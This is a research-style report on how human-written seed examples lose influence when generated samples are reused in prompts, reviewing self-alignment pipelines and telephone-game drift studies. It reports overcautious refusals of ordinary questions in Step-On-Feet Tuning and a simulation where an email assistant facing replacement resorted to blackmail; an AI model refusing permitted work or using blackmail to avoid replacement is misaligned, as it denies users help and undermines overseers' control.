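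These counts exaggerate how much influence the seeds lose, because generated samples can retain traits of the seeds. A candid letter modelled on a candid seed still makes candid output more likely when it appears in a later prompt.

### Influence that arrives second-hand

We can include this indirect influence by assigning each example a "seed content", which is 1 for a seed and 0 for a sample that is no more like the seeds than what the generator writes without examples. If all the seed letters are candid and the generator is candid 40% of the time without examples, a seed content of 0.5 means that 70% of the letters are candid, halfway between 40% and 100%.

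The main assumption is that a new sample has, on average, λ times the mean content of the examples in its prompt, where λ is the carry-over. In the chain of single letters, λ was 0.63.

With seeds only, the mean content of every prompt is 1, so every new sample has a content of λ.

With six seeds and two generated samples, the generated samples have some content x. A new sample then has a content of λ(0.75 + 0.25x). In the long run new samples have the same content as the generated ones before them, so x = λ(0.75 + 0.25x), which gives

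x = 0.75λ / (1 − 0.25λ)

Suppose we draw prompt examples uniformly from a pool of size N with total content T. Each new sample adds λT/N to the total, so the total grows by a fraction λ/N while the pool grows by a fraction 1/N. Each time the pool doubles, its total content therefore grows by a factor of about 2^λ, and its mean content changes by a factor of 2^(λ−1). The mean starts at 1 when N is 175, so at size N it is (N/175)^(λ−1), and a new sample has λ times that.

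If prompts use only the last round's output, each round multiplies the content by λ, which leaves λ^t after t rounds.

| Reuse rule | Content of a new sample | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | λ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Six seeds, two generated | 0.75λ / (1 − 0.25λ) | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Uniform draws, N = 52,620 | λ(N/175)^(λ−1) | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Last round only, t = 10 | λ^t | 0.11 | 0.001 |

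The quota dilutes human content very little compared with using only seeds. Uniform draws dilute it much more, though less than the seeds' share of the pool would suggest. At the end of the run, seeds are 0.3% of the pool, but with λ at 0.8 the pool's mean human content is still 0.32, about 99% of which comes from generated samples.

Uniform draws preserve the seeds this well because samples that joined early keep reappearing in prompts. If you trace back from the last sample to one of its eight examples at random, then to one of that example's own examples, and so on, you reach a seed after about seven steps on average, even though the generator has written more than 52,000 samples. With last-round-only reuse, the number of steps always equals the number of rounds. When λ is 0.8, ten large rounds leave 0.11 of the seeds' content, but producing the same dataset in 300 rounds of 175 samples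 would leave almost none.

Reserving even a small share of each prompt for seeds preserves more human content than drawing uniformly from a large pool. If seeds fill a share q of each prompt, the long-run human content is qλ / (1 − (1 − q)λ). With one seed in every eight examples, this is 0.33 when λ is 0.8 and 0.11 when λ is 0.5. Uniform draws fall below those levels once the pool reaches about 14,000 samples when λ is 0.8, or about 3,500 when λ is 0.5.

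A steady supply of new human text has the same effect as a quota. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) uses this design for retraining. Each generation of models trains on 4,000 posts from an accumulated pool, which then receives a fixed mix of generated and newly sampled human posts. If people wrote a quarter of everything in the invented pool, uniform draws would put two human examples in the average prompt, and the content would settle at 0.5 with λ at 0.8. But to reach that share alongside the 52,445 generated samples, people would have to write almost 17,500. Reserving two places in each prompt for human examples achieves the same result with the original 175, although those examples are then reused many times.

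*Drift No More?* (2025) found that in long conversations, models' drift from their original context levelled off, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. The parallel with reusing generated samples is loose, but a human-written seed in every prompt works somewhat like such a reminder.

### What determines carry-over

A simple Bayesian model shows what λ might depend on. Suppose the property is a score, such as how candid a letter is from 0 to 10, and that the generator's prior over the right score is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Individual letters also vary around the right score in a bell curve. The generator's best estimate after k examples is then

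(κ × prior mean + k × examples' mean) / (κ + k)

where κ is the variance between letters written with the same aim, divided by the variance of the prior. In effect, the prior counts as κ extra examples. If the prior mean is 4, eight seeds average 9, and κ is 2, the estimate is (2 × 4 + 8 × 9) / 10 = 8. That is four-fifths of the way from 4 to 9, so

λ = k / (k + κ)

With eight examples, λ is 0.8 if the prior is worth two examples and 0.5 if it is worth eight.

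The same formula applies to yes-or-no properties with a standard prior. *BayesBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models' predictions change with evidence, compares those predictions with an ideal forecaster's. The forecaster starts by treating every coin bias as equally likely. After t flips, it puts the chance of heads at (1 + number of heads) / (2 + t), so its prior has the same weight as two flips.

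κ could also be much smaller. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) calls the same quantity the "prior sample size" and describes a toy case in which three examples with reversed labels almost reverse the model's preference between the labels. The prior there must be worth well under three examples.

If κ stays fixed, longer prompts slow the dilution. Using sixteen examples instead of eight would raise λ from 0.8 to 0.89, and the content at the end of the uniform-draw run would rise from 0.26 to 0.47. Where λ was 0.5 with eight examples, the final content would rise from 0.03 to 0.10.

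Real models may not use the extra examples so fully. Gupta and colleagues modeled how language models respond to coin flips by fitting a discount γ, which multiplies the weight of all earlier flips each time a new one is added. The total weight therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.88, so even a very long series has the weight of about eight undiscounted flips. For the instruction-trained version, γ was 0.47, so the total is less than the weight of two.

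Their formula also discounts the prior, so λ could still be high, but the output depends mostly on the last few examples. Their order therefore matters under a quota. Suppose the six seeds come first and the two generated samples last. With the instruction-trained Llama's discount, the seeds would have only 21% of the total weight instead of 75%, and the long-run content would fall from 0.75 to 0.46 with λ at 0.8. With the discount for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.91, the seeds would keep 68% of the weight. Coin flips are a poor guide to how models process a list of letters, but shuffling the examples would be an easy precaution.

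### How many examples would preserve a seed forever

With a fixed number of examples per prompt, the human content eventually falls to zero under both uniform draws and last-round-only reuse. Chazelle and Wang worked out how quickly the number of examples would have to grow to prevent this in chains of Bayesian learners.

Their first theorem covers a finite set of hypotheses, such as "candid" and "reassuring". Learner t keeps the original hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 − ε if it receives

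m = (4/d²) ln(nt / εp)

examples, where n is the number of hypotheses, p is the prior probability of the original one, and d measures how different its data look from those of its closest rival. The important part is that m grows only as the logarithm of t.

For the earlier chain of letters, d² is 0.64. By the theorem, a candid aim stays at least 90% likely at every step if the number of letters grows from 25 at the first step to 68 at the thousandth and 111 at the millionth. These numbers are probably much larger than necessary.

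This slow growth is enough because the hypotheses are distinct, so the chance that a learner picks the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of examples. Under this schedule, the bound on the chance of an error at step t falls as 1/t², and the sum of these chances stays small however long the chain runs.

A score that can take any value is harder to preserve. Each learner's estimate moves a little towards the prior, and the next learner has no way of correcting it. The share of the original difference that survives is the product of all the values of λ along the chain. If the number of examples grows as κt, the product is

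1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

which still goes to zero. With κt² examples, about 27% survives forever, but the tenth learner already needs 200 examples if κ is 2. Chazelle and Wang's theorem for this case, which assumes normal distributions, shows that growth slightly faster than t is enough. The required number is also proportional to κ, so a stubborn prior makes the task harder at every step.

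Learners need far fewer examples when they don't always learn from their immediate predecessor. In hopped learning, as Chazelle and Wang call it, each learner picks a teacher at random from everyone who came before, including the original source. The number of examples then has to grow only slightly faster than log t to keep the average estimate close to the original.

Hopped learning resembles uniform draws from an accumulated pool, because the oldest material can still be drawn in both cases. If the number of examples stays fixed, the average influence of the original source falls in proportion to t^(λ−1), the same power law as for the pool of 175 seeds. A hopped learner gets all its examples from a single teacher, whereas eight examples from a pool usually come from several different prompts. This difference doesn't change the average in the linear model, but it makes the influence vary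 less from prompt to prompt in the pool.

The theorems are mostly a reason not to rely on longer prompts in a pipeline, since a prompt has limited room and a quota prevents the loss without making the prompt longer. Small improvements in how much each step passes on can still matter because they compound along the chain. After 20 steps, a λ of 0.8 leaves 1% of the seed's content, while a λ of 0.95 leaves 36%. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) simulated chains in which every learner also saw one new observation of its own, and it too found a non-linear relationship between how much each learner could communicate to the next and how well the chain performed after 20 generations.

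### Where the linear model fails

The formulas assume that the output changes in proportion to the prompt. This isn't true of the generator in the first worked example, where each formal example in the prompt doubles the odds of formal writing and each casual one halves them. If all 175 seeds are formal and the pipeline draws uniformly, that generator keeps writing formally about 97% of the time, whatever the size of the pool. Most prompts contain seven or eight formal examples, which is enough to produce another formal sample.

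But if 30% of the seeds are casual, formal writing almost disappears. Its share falls far below the 20% that the generator produces without examples, so reuse has amplified the generator's tendency to write casually. The boundary between the two outcomes is about 80% formal seeds. Under the linear model, the formal share would slowly return to 20% in both cases.

Some real models may have such thresholds. In *BayesBench*'s coin-flip test, smaller models often made predictions too close to 0.5, while larger ones often made predictions closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justified. A generator that exaggerates its examples in this way could have a carry-over above 1 for some properties. Any bias in the seeds towards those properties would then grow each round until nearly every sample shared it.

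Even weak filters can also change the outcome, as in the chain of letters. With candid seeds and λ at 0.8, uniform draws slowly lower the candid share of the pool towards 40%. If a filter discards one in ten reassuring letters, the share moves towards 53% instead.

A strong filter can create a property that none of the seeds had. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) put samples from a pool into a prompt, added the model's continuations to the pool, and kept the best. In one test, they started with ten random ten-digit binary strings and used those with the most 1s as examples. In 16 of 20 runs, this produced a string of all 1s. No value of λ could predict this from the starting strings. The table above has no row for reuse by score because the outcome depends on whether the score favours, opposes or ignores the seeds' properties.

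The linear model counts eight near-duplicates of one letter as eight separate pieces of evidence, but the repetition may affect a generator more strongly than that count implies. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes how surface features that recur across examples reinforce themselves. Novelty filters limit this repetition, but they also reject samples that closely copy a seed, which have the highest seed content. A strict filter on wording could therefore lower the effective λ for any property that depends on wording.

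Each property has its own λ. If topic has a carry-over of 0.8 and stance has one of 0.5, the first generated sample preserves topic 1.6 times as well as stance. By the end of the uniform-draw run, topic is preserved about nine times as well. Someone who checks only that the dataset still covers the seeds' topics could easily miss that almost nothing remains of their stance.

### Measuring carry-over with marked seeds

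Measuring λ would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write two sets of seeds that are alike except for one property, such as candid and reassuring letters on the same subjects. They would generate samples from prompts with each set and calculate

λ = (output from set A − output from set B) / (seeds in set A − seeds in set B)

If 88% of the letters are candid after eight candid seeds and 8% are candid after eight reassuring ones, λ is the difference, 0.8. With 500 letters from each set of seeds, the standard error would be about 0.02. Taking the difference cancels out the candid letters the generator would have written regardless of the seeds.

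Mixed prompts containing one to seven candid letters would show whether the output changes linearly with the number of candid letters or shifts at a threshold. The researchers should then replace the seeds with generated letters that are equally candid. If the output changes, generated examples don't have the same effect as human-written ones, and the formulas need another term. The last step would be to run the whole pipeline twice, once with each set, and check the formulas' predictions against how quickly the two datasets converge.

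The property tracked has to be the one that matters. An arbitrary mark, such as ending every letter with the day of the week, is easy to count, but its survival doesn't show whether the letters are still candid.

Watermarks have the same weakness. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) shows how to detect that a model was trained on text with a statistical watermark, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to 100,000 instruction–answer pairs generated with the Self-Instruct protocol. The watermark makes the generator favour certain words, which depend on the few words before them. Watermarked seeds in a prompt would therefore probably pass on the watermark only where the generator reuses the same short phrases, so the test would mainly measure copying.

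Meyerson and colleagues ran something close to a marked-seed test. They filled each prompt with strings one digit away from either all 1s or all 0s, and the model's new strings were significantly closer to whichever kind the prompt contained. This shows that the property passes from examples to output, but they tested only one step and did not estimate what share survives.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring λ in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They started chains from 20 human texts, passed each text through 50 steps, and plotted properties of the final text against those of the original. The slope of the fitted line is the share of the original differences between the texts that survives, which in a linear chain is λ^50. They define the strength of the pull towards a common endpoint as 1 minus this slope.

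After 50 steps, however, the slope can only distinguish values of λ close to 1. A λ of 0.95 gives a slope of 0.08, while 0.8 and 0.5 both give almost zero. Perez and colleagues published the text properties at every step, so anyone could estimate λ from the first few steps instead. That estimate would apply to prompts with a single text, and a prompt with eight examples could have a much higher carry-over.

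*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measures how well chains of models pass on knowledge of a task with known rules, and uses controls to separate what the chain loses from what the message loses. It notes that earlier studies of such chains did not measure this. Similar controls would be useful for pools of prompt examples, but there seems to be no published estimate of λ for a pool that grows as the model's outputs are added to it.

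Existing data provide only weak checks. A straight line fitted to the five random-draw results for Ren and colleagues' acronym pool has a slope of 0.11, which would mean that about a tenth of the difference between starting mixes survived. The standard error is 0.5, so the data are compatible with losing all of the difference or almost none of it. For Self-Instruct, the formulas predict that the seeds' influence levels off almost immediately. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by plotting each generated sample's similarity to the seeds in order of generation, allowing for the novelty filter.

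## Self-alignment from a few hand-written value demonstrations

In most of the pipelines above, the seeds show tasks, and any values they carry are incidental. Self-alignment pipelines use seeds that show how an assistant should behave, such as admitting when it doesn't know something. The pipeline prompts a model with a few of these demonstrations, has it answer thousands of questions in the same manner, and then trains it on its own answers. Dromedary, Step-On-Feet Tuning and ISARA all work this way, but only ISARA puts generated answers back into its prompts.

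### Dromedary's five demonstrations

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out to turn LLaMA-65B, a model with no training in following instructions, into an assistant with very little human writing. They used 195 seed prompts, 16 written principles and five worked demonstrations, which came to fewer than 300 lines. The pipeline had four steps:

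1. LLaMA wrote about 367,000 instructions. Most came from Self-Instruct's 175 seeds. For the rest, LLaMA proposed topics for 20 kinds of difficult question, such as those that need legal expertise, and then wrote questions about these topics.
2. LLaMA answered each instruction after reading all the principles and demonstrations. Before each answer, it wrote a note naming the principles that applied.
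3. The researchers trained LLaMA on the 259,000 or so answers that passed a filter, leaving out the principles, demonstrations and notes.
4. The trained model wrote longer answers, and the researchers trained the original LLaMA on those to produce the final Dromedary.

The demonstrations stayed fixed as the number of instructions grew, and no generated answer became an example in a later prompt. Sun and colleagues describe a growing pool of tasks, which suggests that generated instructions did return to the prompts, but they also say they followed Alpaca's recipe, which draws only on seeds.

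The five demonstrations are about the US president in 2025, a person called Zhiqing Sun (one of the researchers), sorting a list, the weather, and the alpaca's family. Their notes cite 13 of the 16 principles. The other three cover unethical requests, whether a question is valid and ethical, and balance on controversial topics. LLaMA therefore had no example of how to refuse a harmful request and had to rely on the written principles and its prior.

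Dromedary refused such requests anyway. On a multiple-choice test of harmlessness, it picked the better answer 91% of the time, compared with 71% for LLaMA. The principles probably explain part of this, but Sun and colleagues left removing individual principles to future work, so nobody knows how much.

Dromedary's answers clearly take their format from the demonstrations. When a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, Dromedary declines "as an AI language model" and then offers a numbered list, as the demonstration about the president does. When a user asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating, Dromedary recommends a library or an internet search, using the layout of the weather demonstration and repeating its grammatical slip.

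The demonstrations were less reliable at teaching the model to admit what it didn't know. In the demonstration about Zhiqing Sun, the assistant says it has no information about him. Asked the same question, the finished model invented a Californian professor born in 1966. Asked about the weather in New York, it gave the city's population, although the assistant in the weather demonstration says it can't check. Sun and colleagues present these answers as failures, so they aren't typical. Still, both questions closely match demonstrations that were in every prompt of the second step. The final model was no longer given those demonstrations, so it may have lost this candour in training.

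The fourth step was a small test of how much of their effect remained without the demonstrations. The prompt gave only a general description of an ethical and reliable assistant, without the demonstrations or the 16 principles. The harmlessness score stayed at 91%, and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 74% to 72%.

### Fixed examples and changing weights

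*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) repeats a cycle like Dromedary's up to seven times, mostly with the smaller LLaMA-2-7B. In each round, the latest model answers a new batch of questions and then trains on its answers. Its prompt contains the 16 principles and some demonstrations, but never any generated answers.

The first version had five fixed demonstrations, two of which were refusals that opened with words like "As an AI language model". After three rounds, about 60% of the model's answers took this form, even though the model had been instructed to be helpful every time it wrote a training answer. When a user wanted to build a wooden enclosure for guinea pigs, the model replied that it lacked "specific information about guinea pig enclosures" and needed more context. Apart from the subject, this is almost word for word the answer in Dromedary's demonstration about Zhiqing Sun. That answer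 was candid because the model knew nothing about him, but a model trained on a large part of the internet can suggest how to build a hutch, so the guinea pig answer was evasive.

The researchers then built a pool of 48 demonstrations, about half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with human revisions throughout. Each batch used four of them, chosen at random. Only five of the 48 (about 10%) were refusals, but after three rounds, 23% of the answers were refusals.

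These two versions allow a rough estimate of carry-over, using the formula for marked seeds:

λ = (60.4 − 23.4) / (40 − 10.4) ≈ 1.25

A value above 1 means that a property, here one that came from the seeds, was amplified. The estimate is only rough because it combines the effects of the prompts and three rounds of retraining, and because the new demonstrations were also more varied and detailed. Without refusal rates for the first two rounds, it is unclear whether refusals became more common over time or were common from the start.

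The researchers published harmlessness and truthfulness scores by round. The table shows three runs with the larger pool. The third model had already gone through preference training, so it was cautious from the start.

| Round | LLaMA-2-7B: harmless, truthful | LLaMA-2-13B: harmless, truthful | Preference-trained 7B: harmless, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | not given | not given | 88%, 57% |
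| 1 | 60%, 38% | 71%, 53% | 84%, 56% |
| 2 | 62%, 38% | 67%, 57% | 81%, 58% |
| 3 | 59%, 41% | 66%, 57% | 76%, 56% |
| 4 | 66%, 43% | 64%, 57% | |
| 5 | 67%, 44% | 64%, 55% | |
| 6 | 67%, 46% | | |
| 7 | 59%, 45% | | |

The harmlessness scores are all multiples of 1/58, so the test evidently had 58 questions, each worth about 1.7 points. Between the first round and the last, LLaMA-2-7B's score fell by one question, which is negligible, and the 13B model's fell by four.

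The preference-trained model's score fell by seven questions out of 58 over three rounds. Perhaps the demonstrations, many of which answer ordinary questions about pets or history, made a cautious model less cautious. The researchers' explanation is that this model already answered as well without examples as with them, so it had nothing to learn from its own answers. With so few questions, chance could also account for much of the drop.

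TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 7B model's rise from 38% to 45% is more reliable, but this was on the multiple-choice version. The researchers suggest that training on its own answers made the model more certain, which helps it choose from a list but not write. Its free-form answers got worse in the last two rounds. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, fell from 4.3 to 3.4 and then rose to 3.7.

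The pool of examples was the same in every round, so dilution of the seeds can't explain any of these changes. The order of the questions also had an effect. When the 7B model answered easy questions first, it scored 67% on harmlessness after seven rounds instead of 59%.

### Generated answers in the prompt

ISARA, introduced in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2024), uses no written principles and reuses generated answers. In the safety experiments, it starts with 64 question–answer pairs about one kind of harm, such as hate speech. The pairs come from an existing dataset, so people selected or annotated them but did not write them for this purpose.

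In each round, the model reads eight pairs and writes a new question. A program then retrieves pairs with similar questions, and the model reads these before writing its answer. Simple filters remove near-copies and very short texts, and the model then trains on the remaining new pairs and again on the 64 seeds.

Each prompt includes one generated pair from every earlier round, and seeds fill the remaining places, so the share of seeds falls slightly each round. A second-round prompt has one generated pair and six or seven seeds, depending on how one reads the paper's formula. Guo and colleagues allow at most four rounds so that seeds always make up at least half of the prompt.

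The percentages below are harmful answers, averaged over three kinds of harm:

| Model | Original model | Original model with seeds in the prompt | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 29.5 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 22.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 34.8 | 15.3 | 21.9 | 18.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 26.9 | 11.7 | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 31.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 27.1 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 5.6 |

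All five models became less harmful between the first round of training and the second. But for three of the four OPT models, which had no other safety training, keeping the seeds in the original model's prompt worked about as well as two rounds of training, or better. Training was clearly better only for the smallest OPT model and LLaMA-7B.

The harmlessness score comes from an automatic judge, which can miss important problems. One test message came from someone who had given a homeless man food that had been in the fridge for over a week. After two rounds of training, OPT-6.7B praised this as very kind and added that homeless people deserve respect and dignity, but it didn't warn about the food. The original model, with seeds in its prompt, pointed out that the food wasn't safe to eat.

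Guo and colleagues report truthfulness only for the finished models. They measured it by how much closer an answer's wording was to a true reference answer than to a false one. LLaMA-7B improved from −7.6 to +3.8, and OPT-6.7B from −7.8 to −5.9. The original models did better than the finished ones when given similar seeds in their prompts, scoring +5.2 and +1.8.

### Telling changed examples from changed weights

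Of the three systems, only ISARA could show how reuse affects values, but its design hides the effect. With λ at 0.8, replacing one of eight seeds with a generated pair lowers the seed content of the next answer from 0.80 to 0.78. That change is too small to explain the fall in LLaMA's harmful answers from 14.9% to 5.6%, so retraining almost certainly caused most of the drop.

Guo and colleagues also compared two rounds of 512 new samples each with a single round of 1,024. Two rounds gave fewer harmful answers: 5.6% rather than 12.8% for LLaMA-7B, and 9.2% rather than 12.0% for OPT-6.7B. They conclude that repeating the cycle helps, which seems right for LLaMA. But the second round had new weights, a new example in the prompt and another session of training on the seeds, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these changes helped.

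The possible combinations make a small grid:

| | Only fixed examples in the prompt | Generated examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Dromedary's second step; ISARA's first round | None of the three systems |
| Retrained weights | Later rounds of Step-On-Feet Tuning | Later rounds of ISARA |

The simplest way to isolate the effect of changing the examples would be to freeze ISARA's model after the first round and have it answer the same new questions twice, once with eight seeds in the prompt and once with some generated pairs among the examples. Any difference beyond chance would come from the examples.

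The top row is the relevant one for a pipeline that never retrains. The bottom row could make reusing answers look less harmful than it would be in that pipeline. A model trained on seed-like answers has a prior closer to the seeds, so its own answers resemble the seeds more, and putting them in the prompt does less damage than it would with the original weights.

### Principles and examples as anchors

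A written principle is in every prompt, so generated samples can't displace it, just as they can't displace the sentence about the screen in Ren and colleagues' light puzzle. It also has no topic or stock phrase for the generator to copy, whereas a demonstration of candour can lead the generator to produce an evasive answer about guinea pigs. A principle can also apply to situations that no demonstration covers, as Dromedary's principle about unethical requests did.

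Principles are also easier to argue about, because anyone can read 16 sentences and object to one of them, while it is much harder to say what a pool of 48 conversations implies. Sun and colleagues regard their list as exploratory and want a wider group to rewrite it.

However, the generator interprets the principle through its prior. Dromedary's third principle is that responses should be "positive, interesting, helpful and engaging". Suppose a generator with this rule has to write the letter about the failing business plan. If its prior favours reassurance, it can easily treat "positive" as a call for flattery, whereas a prior that favours candour might lead it to give an honest warning as the more helpful response. Both responses would fit a reading of the principle, but a single candid letter in the prompt would have made clear what the principle's writer meant.

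Repeating the principle in each round's instruction doesn't correct the generator's misinterpretation of it. The principle shifts the prior to which the output returns, but the output then settles at the generator's interpretation of the principle, so a misinterpretation in the first round persists in every later round.

Guo and colleagues also object on practical grounds that good principles take expertise to write, and that small models may be unable to apply an abstract idea like harmlessness even when they could imitate an example. The second objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because current models follow written instructions far better than LLaMA-7B did.

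The best evidence on this question comes from the two versions of *Step-On-Feet Tuning*. Both used the same principles, but changing the demonstrations reduced refusals from 60% to 23%. At least for that model, including principles in every prompt was not enough to counteract misleading examples. A pipeline can keep the principles in every prompt and also reserve a few places for human demonstrations that show what the vaguer principles mean, which only takes up some space.

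### Successors that start from a written document

More recent systems tend to keep the principles and drop the demonstrations. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "Model Spec", a document that describes how a model should behave and why. The spec's eight sections are adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The model being trained, Qwen 3.6-27B, does everything else. It invents moral dilemmas, writes criteria for judging each answer, answers the dilemmas, and grades the answers.

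The dilemmas come in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone gave the assistant permission. A model that has only picked up a cautious tone would respond the same way to both, so the pairs test whether it can apply the document to the situation.

After one cycle of training, the model's score for carrying out harmful requests with software tools fell from 22.6 to 14.8. In a simulation where an email assistant faces replacement, the rate of blackmail and other unethical actions fell from 79% to 4%.

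When Zhang and colleagues had the model grade answers only against the document, without the specific criteria, the harm score rose to 26.7, above where it started. With only the specific criteria, the score fell to 16.1, but the unethical actions in the email simulation hardly improved. General principles worked well once the model had turned them into concrete criteria for each case, which is roughly what demonstrations do in Dromedary.

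A pilot experiment suggests why the document alone gave so little guidance. The model answered a sample of simpler safety questions with the document in its prompt, then judged that all of its answers complied. The answers may have been fine, but a model that interprets a principle in its own way when answering will probably interpret it the same way when grading.

Other systems have the model write the principles too. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a model writes a guideline for a newly observed type of attack, revises it based on its own mistakes, and then trains until it no longer needs the guideline in its prompt. This saves human work, but the guideline contains no human judgement beyond what the model already had, so repeating it in every prompt would keep the output close to the model's prior.

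### Tests that vary the seeds' values

No published test seems to give the same pipeline two sets of demonstrations with different values and follow both through several rounds of reuse. The two versions of Step-On-Feet Tuning come closest, since they differ in how often their examples include refusals. But the researchers were trying to fix a fault, and they measured refusals only at the end.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the values by training with different versions of the document. The most effective version balanced helpfulness with harmlessness and included reasons. This shows that the content of written values affects the result, but the experiment ran for a single cycle and used no demonstrations.

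*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* gives a model three examples from the training set and prompts it to write a one-paragraph biography of someone in a given profession. Researchers could adapt this setup to run the marked-seed test with frozen weights, using one set of seed biographies that fit the stereotype of each profession and another set that go against it.

Contrasting demonstrations are harder to choose for moral values. If one set is decent and the other cruel, a model with safety training may refuse to imitate the cruel set, and the test would mostly measure that training. Candour and tact would make a better pair, because thoughtful people disagree about how to balance them and a model has no obvious reason to refuse either. The test should also be run with and without a written principle favouring candour, to show whether the principle or the examples do more to keep the later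 letters honest.

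## Toxicity and tone in text passed from model to model

Without such a test, some evidence comes from experiments that track the tone and stance of a single text as it passes from model to model. In the telephone-game experiments that Perez and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, rude texts soon became mild. How much else in the texts survived depended mostly on what the instruction allowed the model to change.

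### Three instructions and four measures

Perez and colleagues took their 20 starting texts from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Every chain used one of three instructions for all 50 steps:

- Rephrase: reword the text without changing its meaning.
- Take inspiration: write a new, original text inspired by it.
- Continue: carry on from where the text ends.

Each step's prompt contained only the instruction and the latest text, so the prompts in a Continue chain no longer included the human text after the first step. The researchers ran five chains for every combination of text, instruction and model. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts.

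Automatic tools measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at every step. A classifier estimated the probability that the text was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. A word-based tool rated positivity from −1 to 1. Difficulty was a readability index that roughly corresponds to years of schooling, and length was the number of characters.

### Estimating where the texts end up

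To summarise the chains, Perez and colleagues fitted the straight line described earlier to each property:

final value = I + s × initial value

Besides the surviving share s and the strength of the pull, 1 − s, the line gives the attractor, the value towards which the texts move. This is the point where the initial and final values are equal:

attractor = I / (1 − s)

Suppose that for letters about the failing business plan, the fitted line for positivity has I = 0.45 and s = 0.25 (the numbers are invented). The attractor is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. If each further 50 steps have the same effect as the first 50, a harsh letter and a warm one change like this:

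| Steps | Harsh letter | Warm letter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 150 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The harsh letter changes far more because it starts further from 0.6. In a pipeline that takes its prompt examples only from the last round, stance would likewise shift most when the seeds start furthest from the generator's default.

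The strength doesn't measure every change in tone. If every letter became 0.3 more positive, the slope would be 1 and the strength would still be zero.

### Which properties changed most

Toxicity had the strongest pull of the four properties. Perez and colleagues compared strengths with a statistical model, which gave these 95% intervals for the differences:

| Comparison | Difference in strength |
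|---|---|
| Toxicity minus positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity minus difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity minus length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Continue minus Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue minus Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration minus Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |

The more freedom an instruction gave, the less the starting text's properties carried over. Continue is a slightly unfair case, because a continuation doesn't need to repeat what came before. The researchers therefore ran another test with Llama-3-8B, always asking for a new text inspired by the old one but allowing anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom again weakened the starting text's influence on every property except length. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, had a similar effect under Rephrase and Take inspiration. *LLM as a Broken Telephone*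 (2025), which tested chains of translations among others, also found that lower temperatures and more restrictive prompts reduced distortion.

A pipeline that asks for new examples is closest to "Take inspiration", so the seeds' influence is likely to fade sooner there than results from "Rephrase" chains suggest.

The models all led to almost the same level of toxicity, close to zero, and the intervals for the differences between them stayed within 0.01. Positivity varied much more between models. Llama-3-8B's attractor was between 0.20 and 0.70 lower than GPT-4o-mini's, so the choice of generator could greatly affect a dataset's tone. With both Llama models, the positivity scores also split into two clusters. A single fitted line can't represent both clusters, and the attractor estimated from it may fall between them, where there are few texts.

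In chains that combined Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the attractor was often, but not always, between the two models' own attractors. This fits Navarro and colleagues' simulations of mixed learners.

### What became of a hostile message

One starting text was a furious comment to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. It rejected any friendship between them and called the other person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". Perez and colleagues printed the texts that GPT-3.5 had produced from it after 50 steps:

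- Under Rephrase, the writer ends the friendship and still objects to the remarks about Vietnam, but politely.
- Under Take inspiration, the text recommends authentic relationships built on empathy and mutual respect.
- Under Continue, it is a tribute to a dear friend who has died.

All three texts are mild, but only the first keeps the writer's position. A toxicity score measures rudeness, so it can't detect this difference. By analogy, a Rephrase chain might make a blunt letter about the business plan tactful while keeping its warning, whereas a Take inspiration chain might produce general encouragement to entrepreneurs.

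Safety training probably isn't the only reason for the mildness. The researchers compared instruction-trained versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B with the base models, which lack that training. Instruction training seemed to strengthen the pull on toxicity but did not clearly move the attractor, so the base models' texts also drifted toward low toxicity.

The toxicity estimates depend on rather few texts. Of the starting texts, Perez and colleagues chose only the five social media comments for their range of toxicity, and abstracts and news articles are rarely rude. A repeat with 100 starting texts gave similar results, though only for Llama-3-8B.

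A model's first output can also be a poor guide to how toxic its texts will be later in a chain. For one starting text under Take inspiration, Mistral-7B's first output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. A team choosing between the two from single outputs might have picked the more toxic one for a long chain.

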